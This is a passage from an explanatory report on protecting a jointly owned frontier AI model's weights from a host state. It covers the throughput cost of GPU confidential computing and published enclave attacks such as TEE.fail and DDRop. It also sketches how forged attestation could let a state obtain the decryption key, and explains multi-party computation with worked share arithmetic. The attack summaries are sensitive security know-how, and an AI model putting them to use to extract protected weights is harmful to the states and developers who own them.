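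Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in reporting small slowdowns. But they also report much worse results. Standard software lost 30 to 40 per cent of its throughput in some configurations, and training was 10 to 13 per cent slower. They attribute the slowdowns to a fixed overhead per command and the encryption of traffic between GPUs.

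The processor sends the GPU a series of commands, each of which starts one piece of the calculation. Protection adds about 12 microseconds per command, because the commands travel through an encrypted channel. In one test, a 9-billion-weight model needed about 185 commands to produce the next token for each of eight users. Protection therefore added about 185 × 12 microseconds, or 2.2 milliseconds, to a step that took 4.5 milliseconds without it.

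Protection delays each command by the same amount, however much work the command starts, so the delay matters less for large models and for servers handling many users at once. Software can also reduce the delay by bundling commands. In a simulated model with about 180 commands per step, protection made each step 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the commands separately, but only 4 per cent longer when it sent them as one bundle.

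The losses of 30 to 40 per cent come largely from a related problem. After each step, the processor copies the chosen tokens back from the GPU. The GPU normally works on the next step during the copy, but under protection the standard software makes it wait. This reduced an 8-billion-weight model's throughput by 34 to 39 per cent. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate software thread, and with this and related changes a 72-billion-weight model on one GPU lost less than 1 per cent in most tests. Standard serving software did not yet include this fix.

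Traffic between GPUs is harder to speed up with software. Engineers often split each weight matrix among several GPUs, which must then exchange partial results and add them up in every layer. Encrypting the links between the GPUs reduces bandwidth by 10 to 18 per cent and makes short messages take about four times as long.

If the illustrative model makes two such exchanges per layer and uses two bytes per number, each token involves about 6.5 megabytes of partial results, and a 1,024-token prompt involves 6.7 gigabytes. The server processes the whole prompt at once, so the GPUs spend much of that time waiting for the links. When the server generates the answer token by token, the GPUs mostly wait for weights to arrive from memory, so the slower links add little delay.

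Protection therefore slows long answers proportionally less. With 1,024-token prompts on eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14 per cent of its throughput when answers were 256 tokens long and about 1 per cent when they were 2,048. These were single runs with an error of around two percentage points, and repeated runs at 2,048 tokens gave a more reliable figure of 3 per cent. At very high loads the loss rose to about 5 per cent. Training slows down more because it requires heavy exchanges at every step. The slowdown rose further, to 24 per cent more time per step, when one model was trained with less precise 8-bit numbers.

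The illustrative model would need all eight GPUs. Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so four can't hold a terabyte of weights, while eight can hold almost 1.5 terabytes. The 3 per cent result is therefore the better guide, though the figure could be somewhat different for another model.

Loading the weights through the encrypted links also takes longer. At the slowest speed in the study, 3.5 gigabytes a second per GPU, eight GPUs working in parallel would need about 36 seconds instead of 2.4. The delay is unimportant for a server that then runs for a week.

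### Why other studies found higher costs

Earlier measurements on single H100 GPUs vary considerably. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found throughput losses of 4 to 8 per cent, which shrank with longer inputs and more simultaneous requests. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, report gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent for two models at a fixed request rate. They divide the difference by the protected throughput; dividing by the unprotected throughput, as Asad and Grunseid do, gives losses of 15 and 17 per cent.

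Schambach and colleagues report an overhead of 35 to 63 per cent for an 8-billion-weight model on an H200. They probably also divide by the protected throughput, because the delay between tokens rose by similar percentages. If so, the loss was 26 to 39 per cent of the unprotected throughput. The table puts the results on that common basis:

| Study | Hardware | Model size | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
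| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200 | 229 billion | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | 229 billion | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | 1 B200 | 8 billion | 34–39% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 7 billion | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | 7 and 30 billion | 15% and 17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | 8 billion | probably 26–39% |

The fixed delay per command probably explains much of the large slowdown for small models on fast chips. But it can't explain why Chrapek and Wang got such different results on the same type of GPU. Wang and colleagues did not measure where the time went, so the cause could be the software, the workload or the cloud machine. They also found that the larger model reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests with protection and about 40 without. They advise operators of similar systems to reserve 15 to 25 per cent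 extra capacity at first and then test their own workload.

Traffic between servers could be a serious problem for models that don't fit on one machine, but none of these studies measured it. Normally a network card can read GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid explain that with protection on, the data has to pass through the main processor on both servers and through the slower encrypted links. This also affects services that read prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another. A new hardware standard could bring the network card into the protected area, but the system Asad and Grunseid tested did not support it.

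Larger protected machines would avoid some of this traffic. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, now in production, extends confidential computing across a rack of 72 GPUs, so a model too large for eight GPUs could still run inside one protected system. The results above cover at most eight GPUs, and a rack that exchanges more data internally might lose more than 3 per cent.

### What 3 per cent means for a large fleet

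An operator that loses 3 per cent of its throughput needs 1 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.031, times as many GPUs to serve the same users. NVIDIA is helping to build a Japanese facility with 27,500 GPUs, which gives a realistic fleet size. The table shows how many more GPUs such a fleet would need at different levels of overhead, assuming a round price of $50,000 per GPU, including its share of the server:

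| Throughput lost | Extra GPUs | Extra 72-GPU racks | Extra hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 419 | 6 | $21 million |
| 3% | 851 | 12 | $43 million |
| 15% | 4,853 | 68 | $243 million |
| 35% | 14,808 | 206 | $740 million |

If protection reduced throughput by 3 per cent, it would add about $43 million to the cost of a fleet worth nearly $1.4 billion, a modest price for control over a model that several states have paid to build. If it reduced throughput by 35 per cent, the project would need over 50 per cent more GPUs, so it would be worth paying engineers to fix the software before buying more hardware.

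## How far enclaves hold when a state controls the building

Chip makers designed enclaves for the cloud, where a customer rents a server from a company it doesn't fully trust. The company controls the server's software, but it has a reputation to protect and little reason to take its machines apart. A host state is a more dangerous opponent. In the running example, South Korea would own the building and the servers and could study them for years. It would also have expert help nearby, since Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which holds the weights inside a GPU. And a leading AI model would be worth far more to South Korea than a typical customer's data is to a cloud company.

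### What the chip makers exclude

AMD's enclave technology, SEV-SNP, is designed to protect virtual machines from a hostile hypervisor, the software that manages them on a server. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that a hostile hypervisor can pause or shut down a virtual machine but should not be able to read its memory or change it unnoticed. However, the design assumes that whoever houses the server will not attack the hardware. In a cloud, one company usually runs the hypervisor and houses the server, so customers who don't trust its hypervisor still have to trust the company not to attack the hardware. South Korea would also both run the hypervisor and house the server.

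Intel's equivalent, TDX, makes similar assumptions. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) notes that both companies encrypt memory, which protects against someone removing a memory module to read it later, but exclude active hardware tampering from their threat models. According to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), they also exclude side channels, such as timing differences that reveal part of a secret, and fault injection, which disturbs a chip to cause errors an attacker can exploit.

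NVIDIA publishes few details of its design, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs it from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100. NVIDIA assumes that an attacker can tap the link between the processor and the GPU, install different firmware or remove the GPU from the server. Its threat model excludes attacks that open the chip package to probe the wiring or the memory inside, where the weights are in plaintext. Gu and colleagues call such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

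That risk would deter a thief with one GPU more than a state with thousands. If a laboratory succeeded with one chip in ten and destroyed the rest, 22 chips would give it a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. At $50,000 each, they would cost $1.1 million. The success rate is invented, the laboratory work would cost extra, and one GPU holds only about an eighth of the illustrative model. Still, the price of ruined chips is unlikely to stop a government.

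South Korea probably wouldn't need to open a GPU. NVIDIA's protection works only together with an enclave on the main processor. The file key and the decrypted weights both pass through that enclave, so breaking the enclave is enough to get both.

### What the attacks achieved

In 2025 and 2026, academic researchers broke these processor enclaves with cheap equipment. Several of the attacks need physical access to the server and control of its software, and a host state has both. One of them, Battering RAM, used a $50 device, according to SecurityWeek, but worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory.

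TEE.fail, an attack developed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, works on DDR5, the current type of memory. The device it uses costs under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, including keys that sign attestations. Because NVIDIA's attestation relies on the processor's enclave, they could also run AI workloads unprotected and still pass the GPU checks.

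*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a device made from only $159 of parts, not counting labour and development. Someone has to visit the server briefly to install the device, and the rest of the attack runs in software. On Intel servers, the researchers read a protected virtual machine's memory without its owner noticing, and got a rogue virtual machine through attestation as if it were running trusted software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that they read the memory only in Intel's default mode, but that the attestation forgery also works in a stricter optional mode.

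Other attacks don't need special hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind attestation from one generation of AMD server chips. Two attacks from November 2026, Mior and Skyfall, let a rogue host read data inside AMD enclaves, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Mior also lets the host forge attestation reports.

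Forged attestation is especially damaging to a shared key, because the other states would hand over the key themselves. South Korea could prepare a server in a laboratory and request a key release for it. The six approving states would see nothing wrong with the server's forged attestation and would send their partial decryptions, which South Korea could combine into the file key.

South Korea would need to break the protection on only one server to get a permanent copy of the weights. A fleet of 27,500 GPUs in servers of eight has about 3,400 servers, all running the same weights, and the other members would have to protect every one for as long as the model was worth stealing. Giving each server its own file key wouldn't help, because every key would unlock the same weights. The other members might not find out about the copy, because South Korea could keep renewing its leases while it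 ran it elsewhere.

### How the makers replied

AMD and Intel responded to TEE.fail on the day researchers disclosed it. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) refers to the company's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

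The makers can fairly reply that their technical documents list the exclusion, though a customer who buys an enclave to keep out the cloud company might reasonably expect more. Either way, a joint project couldn't buy a server processor that closes the gap. AMD fixed another physical attack in December 2025, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that attack as outside the company's threat model too. TEE.fail and Battering RAM are harder to fix. Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces them largely to the way server processors encrypt memory, which only new hardware can change. An older Intel design for consumer chips resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Sakurai concludes that waiting for stronger hardware is not realistic as of 2026.

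### The power of the chip maker

Even an unbreakable enclave would depend on its manufacturer. A verifier believes an attestation report because Intel, AMD or NVIDIA has certified the key that signed it. Anyone who controls the manufacturer's certifying keys could certify an ordinary program's key, and that program's false reports would pass every check. Asad and colleagues write that an AMD customer swaps trust in many parties for "concentrated trust in one". The customer also has to trust that the silicon has no back door and that the security firmware has no exploitable flaws.

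All three companies are American. Suppose the US government ordered one of them to certify a false enclave in an American data centre, then asked the other members to approve what looked like one more server. With five foreign approvals and its own, the government would get the file key delivered to a machine it could read. It would have seized the model by itself, which the six-of-nine rule was supposed to prevent. It is unclear whether such an order would survive in court, and a company caught complying would probably lose customers around the world. But the other members would have no technical way to detect the false certificate.

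The US government could also use the chip makers to stop the model from running. Intel supplies the certificates, revocation lists and data on trusted versions that verifiers use to judge a report. If it revoked the Korean servers' certificates, their attestations would fail. The members run their own verifiers, so they could agree to ignore the revocation, but they couldn't easily tell whether Intel had acted under political pressure or because someone had stolen the keys. Even if they ignored it, new servers would still need new certificates from Intel.

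Withholding updates would work more slowly. Intel (2026) announced fixes for high-severity flaws in TDX in February, and it announced more in August. Without the fixes, the members would have to choose between running the model on machines with known flaws and switching it off.

An update can also remove a protection. *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AMD had disabled memory encryption on consumer chips through a firmware update without telling customers. Days later, AMD cited user feedback and said it would restore the feature in July (Roach, 2026, *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs*). These were desktop chips rather than server enclaves, and users noticed the change. The members could also reject unfamiliar firmware, but if its source code is secret, they can't check what an approved version does.

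Power over the model is spread less evenly than the key shares are. Six members could vote to run the model against American wishes, but they would be running it on chips whose certificates and updates come from American companies.

### Guards and proof of location

The most direct defence against the host is to keep it away from the servers. Guards and technicians from several member states could staff the building together, so that nobody opened a server without foreign witnesses. This works only if the host can't bribe or deceive the witnesses and lets them stay. If South Korea expelled them, the other states would refuse to renew the leases, but with weekly leases South Korea might still have several days to extract the weights from running servers. A switch that let the guards erase every server at once would shorten that period, if they had time to use it.

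Monitoring a cluster's cables would make it harder to send stolen weights over the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps record hashes of the traffic, and an inspector can later demand the data behind any hash and check that it matches. The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. But the taps wouldn't detect weights carried out of the building on a disk.

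Physical security has traditionally taken 1 to 1.5 per cent of the cost of building a data centre, or $5 million to $7.5 million for a $500 million building, though many operators now spend more, according to the industry association SIA's *Securing Data Centers* (2025). This share comes from ordinary commercial sites, which can call the police, so it is a poor guide to the cost of resisting the local government. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that new AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and says security is simpler and cheaper if operators include it from the start.

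Guards also can't protect a server that is somewhere else, and ordinary attestation doesn't show where a chip is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation to a connection. In every case, an attacker could still relay an honest server's attestation, so that a user who had checked that server sent data to a malicious one.

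One remedy is a list of approved machines. In Sakurai's scheme, the organisation that guards a site signs the unique identity number of each processor there, and the verifier checks that the number in an attestation is on the list. This would defeat the forgery from a secret laboratory, because the chip maker's certificate ties a stolen signing key to the processor it came from, which would not be on the list. The check adds about 5 milliseconds. Proof of Cloud gets a similar result from a separate security chip in the server, and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. Either delay is negligible when a server starts. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out Intel's own draft format for such statements of ownership.

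A project of nine states would probably want a shared list of where each processor is. Sakurai describes an existing one, run by the Proof of Cloud Alliance, whose independent members witness machines in person and add new ones by majority vote. Sakurai considers this expensive compared with letting each organisation sign for its own machines, but a project whose members distrust the host has good reason to pay for witnesses.

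These schemes show only that a machine belongs to an approved site. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the machines at the site, and Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud provider won't attack its own servers because doing so would lose it business. A host state might accept that loss. A chip maker could also put an approved identity number in a false certificate.

Sakurai's method covers Intel, AMD and Arm enclaves, so the members could use several types and stop approving one if researchers broke it. But a model running on all three types would be exposed to the weakest of them. Intel and AMD are both American companies, so using both would not reduce the project's dependence on the United States. Arm is based in Britain, but Sakurai tested the Arm version on an emulator because no production hardware was available.

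### Sealed machines and fortified buildings

The project could instead put each server in a tamper-responding enclosure, a box that erases the keys if its sensors detect someone opening or drilling into it. Banks protect payment keys in small devices of this kind. An eight-GPU server is much larger and needs constant cooling and occasional repairs, so it is harder to seal. The enclosure would also have to erase the weights in GPU memory before an attacker could read them.

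Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building protection for the back of the chip into the silicon. This could hinder a laboratory that tries to probe a chip from behind, but Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop all target the connection to memory outside the processor.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for a whole data centre meant to protect models against the most capable states. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts and connects them through data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. The report calls for mathematical proofs that the most sensitive components behave as specified. It presents such a centre as buildable today with proven technology and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes.

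These centres are less convenient to use because they have limited connections, fixed software and little physical access. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software would suit the joint project, because at least six governments have to review every change. But a fortified building works best against outsiders. If the host state is the attacker, the members still need foreign staff inside and a way to erase the model before the host takes over.

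### Chips that no single state controls

Only different chips would reduce the dependence on American manufacturers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, examine how rival states could trust a proposed security processor attached to each AI chip. They doubt existing commercial designs would be adequate, because their makers planned for less determined attackers and rushed to beat competitors to market. An open-source design would be easier to inspect, but Aarne and Petrie note that a subtle back door could still go undetected. They suggest that states design the parts together and justify each choice to one another, which would make a back door harder to hide.

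States that can't work together could use two security processors, each made by a different bloc to the same specification, in a device that locks if their outputs differ. Both blocs would then have to cooperate to produce a false attestation. In the joint project, one processor could be American and the other made by a group of other members. A state that helped make neither could trust the pair as long as it believed the two makers wouldn't collude.

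The two processors would still need a sealed enclosure, since an attacker could otherwise tamper with the part that compares their outputs. Aarne and Petrie propose nested enclosures, each designed and made by a different bloc. They expect the enclosures to be harder to get right than the processors, because engineers can check a chip's logic mathematically but have no comparable method for a physical seal.

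Aarne and Petrie suggest, as an example, that duplication might raise the security overhead from 5 to 10 per cent. If that were a share of hardware cost, securing the $1.4 billion fleet would go from costing about $69 million to $138 million. That looks affordable, but the percentages are illustrative rather than measured, and they don't account for the time nine governments would need to agree on a design.

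The second processor wouldn't need the most advanced factory. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) discusses chips assembled from several smaller pieces on a shared silicon base. If the base contains the security circuits, it can monitor and control all traffic between the pieces, even if they come from untrusted makers. Such bases typically use old 65- or 90-nanometre processes, so a state could realistically have them made in a domestic factory it trusts. But the maker of the AI chip would have to agree to build on a base that another state controls.

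## Running a model on secret shares: multi-party computation

An enclave protects the weights only as long as its chip resists attack. Multi-party computation (MPC) doesn't rely on the chip. The project splits every weight into shares and gives each participating state one share of every weight. The states then run the model together, each on its own machines, and none of them ever holds a readable weight. Nobody has to trust Intel or the guards at a Korean data centre, though the company that trained the model would still have to delete its own copy. But the states have to exchange messages thousands of times for every token, which has so far limited the method to models much smaller than the leading ones.

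### Adding and multiplying shares

Most of these systems use a simpler kind of sharing than Shamir's, in which the shares add up to the secret. Suppose Japan and Germany run a model with a single weight, 7, on a single input, 5. They do all arithmetic modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits. Japan's shares are random, and Germany gets whatever makes the totals right:

| | Japan | Germany | Total |
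|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 62 | 45 | 107, which leaves 7 |
| Input | 38 | 67 | 105, which leaves 5 |

To add the weight and the input, each state adds its share of the weight to its share of the input. Japan gets 100, which leaves 0, and Germany gets 112, which leaves 12. These add up to 12, the correct sum. To multiply a secret by a number that everyone knows, each state multiplies its own share by that number. The states don't need to exchange messages for either operation.

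Multiplying two secrets is harder. The product of 62 + 45 and 38 + 67 includes 62 × 67, and neither state knows both of those numbers. The usual solution, which the cryptographer Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses a triple of extra numbers prepared in advance. Two of them, a and b, are random, and the third, c, is their product. Nobody who takes part in the calculation knows them, but each state has a share of all three:

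| | Japan | Germany | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 4 | 51 | 53 | 104, which leaves 4 |
| b = 3 | 83 | 20 | 103, which leaves 3 |
| c = 12 | 40 | 72 | 112, which leaves 12 |

Each state subtracts its share of a from its share of the weight and sends the result to the other. Japan sends 11 and Germany sends −8, so both learn that the weight is a + 3. They do the same with the input and b. Japan sends −45 and Germany sends 47, so both learn that the input is b + 2. Since a and b are random and unknown, every weight from 0 to 99 remains equally likely.

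The product they want is (a + 3) × (b + 2), or c + 3b + 2a + 6. Each state can now calculate its share of this alone:

- Japan: 40 + 3 × 83 + 2 × 51 + 6 = 397, which leaves 97
- Germany: 72 + 3 × 20 + 2 × 53 = 238, which leaves 38

Only one of them adds the 6. The two shares total 135, which leaves 35, or 7 × 5.

Each triple can safely be used only once, because if the states hid two weights with the same a, the difference between the published numbers would equal the difference between the weights. The recipe also works on Shamir's shares, because it only adds shares and multiplies them by known numbers. In a six-of-nine scheme, any six states could therefore run the model while the other three were offline.

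### Why some steps need many exchanges

A round is an exchange in which every party must wait for the others' messages. Matrix products need few rounds relative to the arithmetic they involve. In the illustrative model, multiplying a list of 16,384 numbers by one weight matrix takes 268 million multiplications, and the states can do all of them in one round with a triple made of matrices. They exchange the masked weights only once, because the weights never change. For every product, each state then sends 16,384 masked inputs of eight bytes each, or 131 kilobytes.

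Matrix products can still take up much of the time. *Comet* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured a model of 6.7 billion weights and found that 60 per cent of the traffic came from matrix-product layers. *LRD-MPC* (Tang, Wang and Annavaram, 2026) reports that sharing data among any number of parties also requires about three times as many multiplications as an ordinary run. The shares are typically 64-bit integers, and *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPUs have no fast matrix multiplication for these. Its software splits each number into four pieces and combines ten smaller products.

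Comparisons need more rounds. The simple activation function ReLU, for example, replaces every negative number with zero. To apply it, the states have to act on the sign of a shared number without learning that sign. In arithmetic modulo 100, let 50 to 99 stand for −50 to −1. If Japan holds 38 and Germany holds 67, the number is 5. If Germany holds 57 instead, the number is 95, which stands for −5. Japan's share is the same in both cases, but the sign changes because it depends on the sum of the two shares.

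Adding 64-bit numbers one digit at a time takes about 64 rounds. Pentyala and colleagues use a newer technique, function secret sharing, in which the states receive single-use keys in advance and each does most of every comparison alone. Their ReLU takes three rounds, and the technique reduced the total for their whole model from 1,549 rounds to 37.

Language models generally use smoother activation functions. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) approximates one of them, GeLU, in four pieces. The approximation is zero below −4, equals its input above 3, and uses a different polynomial on each of two intervals in between. The parties compute both polynomials, run three comparisons, and multiply each piece by a secret 0 or 1, so that only the right piece remains and nobody learns which one it was.

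Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions that add up to one, takes a longer chain of steps. The parties find the largest score, subtract it from the others, take exponentials, add them up and divide. Finding the largest of 128 scores takes a knockout tournament with seven stages, or 21 rounds at three rounds per comparison. Dong and colleagues approximate the exponential of x by calculating 1 + x/32 and squaring it five times in sequence.

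Even rounding can require the states to exchange messages. MPC stores fractions as whole numbers, so with two decimal places 1.50 becomes 150. Multiplying 150 by 150 gives 22,500, which represents 2.2500. That has four decimal places, so the states have to drop two digits before continuing. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have shown it is insecure for each state to simply round its own share, and uses a method with messages instead.

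### Hidden prompts and hidden weights

Papers on "secure inference" cover two different problems. Much of the research aims to hide a user's prompt from the company that runs the model. The company can know the weights, and in some systems they are public. A joint project has to hide the weights from the states whose machines run the model, so speed records set with public weights are of limited use to it.

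Pentyala and colleagues won a 2026 competition with predictions that took under 10 milliseconds each. But the model had only 800,000 weights, and they were public. When weights are public, the servers can compute matrix products without exchanging messages, because each server multiplies its share of the input by the weights directly.

Dong and colleagues split each weight into three secret shares and gave each of three parties two of them, so any two parties could rebuild the weight. Their system took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. They reported in 2023 that, to their knowledge, this was the first MPC run of a model that large.

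Yan and colleagues also shared the weights. Before their improvements, two models of about 7 billion weights took over an hour to write 16 tokens after a 512-token prompt, and communication took up over 90 per cent of that time. Their system, Comet, predicts which activations will be zero and skips them. The parties learn how many are zero, but not which ones. Comet ran 1.87 to 2.63 times as fast as earlier systems, which at best would cut an hour to about 23 minutes. These are the best-documented runs with shared weights, though there may be larger ones. The illustrative model is over 140 times as large as either model.

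Larger models have run faster when one party could read the weights. In Sigma, by Gupta and colleagues, the model's provider knows the weights, and the user's prompt is the secret. Sigma took 38 seconds to produce a token from a 128-token prompt with a model of 13 billion weights, not counting the time to prepare the single-use keys. The two machines exchanged 18.9 gigabytes over a local network.

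*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) improved on Sigma by generating its comparison steps automatically in a standard form. It treats the weights as public by default. On BERT-large, an older model with about 330 million weights that processes text but doesn't generate it, the time for 128 tokens fell from 4.0 to 3.0 seconds. Each run exchanged 2.4 gigabytes of data and used up 37 gigabytes of keys. LLaMA-7B took 8.9 seconds for 64 tokens and used up 134 gigabytes of keys.

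Mixture-of-experts models, such as the illustrative one, raise a further problem because the choice of expert depends on the text. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen et al., 2026) studies a server that holds the unencrypted weights but must not learn the prompt. Seeing which expert was chosen would reveal something about the current token. Running every expert would hide the choice, but lose the savings in computation that experts are meant to provide. The server instead multiplies each expert's weights by an encrypted 0 or 1 and adds the results, which gives an encrypted copy of the chosen expert, and then runs only that copy. With this method, a model 63 times as large took 15.2 times as long to run.

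The selection still processes every expert's weights for each token. A joint project could avoid this by letting the states see which experts the model uses. That would reveal something about users' questions but probably little about the weights, which the project most wants to protect.

| Study | Who can read the weights | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Nobody | 7 billion weights | About 5 minutes per token |
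| Yan and colleagues, baseline | Nobody | 6.7 and 7 billion | Over 60 minutes for 16 tokens |
| Gupta and colleagues | The provider | 13 billion | 38 seconds for one token |
| Shen and colleagues | The server | 63 times the smaller model | 15.2 times the run time |
| Ma and colleagues | Everyone, by default | 330 million | 3.0 seconds for 128 tokens of input |
| Pentyala and colleagues | Everyone | 0.8 million | Under 10 milliseconds per prediction |

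The times are not directly comparable, because the hardware, networks and prompt lengths differ. Shen and colleagues write that researchers have designed most of these systems for relatively small models such as BERT and GPT-2, while the models in practical use are up to a hundred times larger.

### A frontier model across continents

If the states were far apart, network delay alone would make the illustrative model prohibitively slow. Suppose each of its 100 layers needs 50 rounds of communication and a message takes 80 milliseconds to travel to another continent and back. The delay is then 50 × 100 × 0.08, or 400 seconds per token.

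Fifty rounds per layer is optimistic. Ma and colleagues project that BERT-large would take 23.4 seconds on a network with a 4-millisecond round trip. Computing takes 2.6 seconds and moving the data takes 11.9, which leaves 8.9 seconds of waiting, or about 2,230 rounds. BERT-large has 24 layers, so this is about 93 rounds per layer, and the figures for a smaller BERT model give the same number. At that rate, the illustrative model would need 9,300 rounds and about 12 minutes per token. A 500-token answer would take more than four days.

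Shared weights would add a few rounds per layer for the matrix products, and longer texts would add stages to the softmax tournament. Faster chips wouldn't shorten the delay. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip between two places 8,000 kilometres apart by cable takes at least 80 milliseconds.

The amount of data is a smaller problem for short texts. In Gupta and colleagues' runs on models with 7 and 13 billion weights, traffic came to about 720 bytes per token for each layer and unit of width. If this holds for the illustrative model, each token needs about 1.2 gigabytes, which takes around a second to send at 10 gigabits per second. A 1,024-token prompt would need 1.2 terabytes, more than the weights themselves, and take 16 minutes. These estimates are probably too low, because attention compares each token with all earlier ones and because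 the provider in those runs knew the weights.

The states would also need a large supply of single-use keys. FuseFSS required about 1.35 gigabytes of keys for each additional token of input to LLaMA-7B. Scaling that figure by layers and width gives about 17 gigabytes per token for the illustrative model, or 8.5 terabytes for a 500-token answer. The project could prepare the keys in advance and deliver them on disks, but each long answer would use up several disks of keys.

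Storage is more manageable. A one-byte weight becomes an eight-byte share, so each state would hold 8 terabytes instead of one. Each would need 44 of the B200 GPUs from the enclave tests to hold its shares, compared with six for the ordinary weights.

### Batching and shorter distances

The states can run many prompts at once in the same communication rounds. With 1,000 prompts, they produce 1,000 tokens every 12 minutes, or one every 0.74 seconds on average. But each user still waits 12 minutes for the next token, and the states must exchange separate data for each prompt. In Pentyala and colleagues' tests, communication time stayed at about 8.6 milliseconds per prediction as the batch size increased beyond 64. Batching would suit a ministry sorting a million documents over several weeks, but would be of little help in a conversation or to an AI agent that has to finish one step before starting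 the next.

A public model can reduce the number of passes through the private one. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) describes a method in which the public model drafts several tokens and the private model checks them in a single secure pass. If four drafted tokens were accepted per pass on average, the delay would fall from 12 minutes to about three minutes per token.

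Weaker protection can save more time. *PermLLM* (2024) lets a provider serve a user without seeing the prompt. It computes the nonlinear functions on readable values in shuffled order, and produced a token in about 3 seconds with a 6-billion-weight model over a wide-area network. But the party that handles the shuffled values can still see which numbers occur, even if it can't tell where they belong.

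Putting all the machines in one building would almost eliminate the delay. At the 0.05-millisecond round trip in Gupta and colleagues' tests, 9,300 rounds take less than half a second. The states could also connect their machines with very fast cables. But the host state could then reach every share and rebuild the weights by reading the memory of enough machines, so the project would again have to rely on guards and enclaves to prevent this.

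Neighbouring states could keep the shares under separate governments without such long delays. Two data centres 100 kilometres apart, on opposite sides of the Dutch–German border, would have a round trip of about 1 millisecond and a delay of 9.3 seconds per token. A six-of-nine quorum couldn't use sites this close together if each member keeps its machine in its own country. The founding members in the Forethought plan include three European states and two each in North America, Asia and Oceania, so any six of them span at least three continents.

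### Parties that cheat

All the language-model results above assume honest-but-curious parties, which follow the procedure but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Malicious parties may also send false numbers, and a state willing to break into an enclave for the weights would presumably be willing to do that too.

False messages can reveal secrets as well as spoil answers. Suppose Germany sends 48 instead of 47 when the two states compare the input with b. They then think the input is b + 3, and the product comes out as 42 instead of 35. The difference, 7, is the weight. In a real model the states don't reveal individual products, but a cheating state could introduce errors that make the final answer depend on particular weights.

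The standard defence gives every shared number a tag, which is that number multiplied by a secret key. The states hold the tag and the key in shares too, so a state that changes a number can't change the tag to match, except by a lucky guess. The states check the tags before they reveal the answer. Tang and colleagues focused on honest-but-curious parties because protection against malicious ones adds overhead. With tags, the states have to store and process a second number alongside each original, so the work would probably at least double. The single-use material also needs tags.

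When a check fails, the honest states know to stop, but they don't get the model's answer. Either state in a two-state system can therefore end the service by cheating or by switching off its machine. If nine states take part and six shares are needed, any six could carry on without the other three.

### The collusion limit

Multi-party computation can't stop a quorum from pooling its shares, however fast it becomes or well it detects cheating. If six shares are enough to run the model, those six contain all the information in the weights. Japan and Germany only have to add 62 and 45 to get the weight. With the illustrative model, one of them would send the other 8 terabytes, which takes under two hours at 10 gigabits per second. The colluding states would then have the weights in an ordinary file, and the other members might never find out.

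*Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes, for a system that combines several organisations' private models, that collusion is limited, so that no single party sees everything in readable form. The number of states that would have to collude depends on the design. Any two of the three parties are enough in Dong and colleagues' system, while every party would have to join in the many-party method that Tang and colleagues use.

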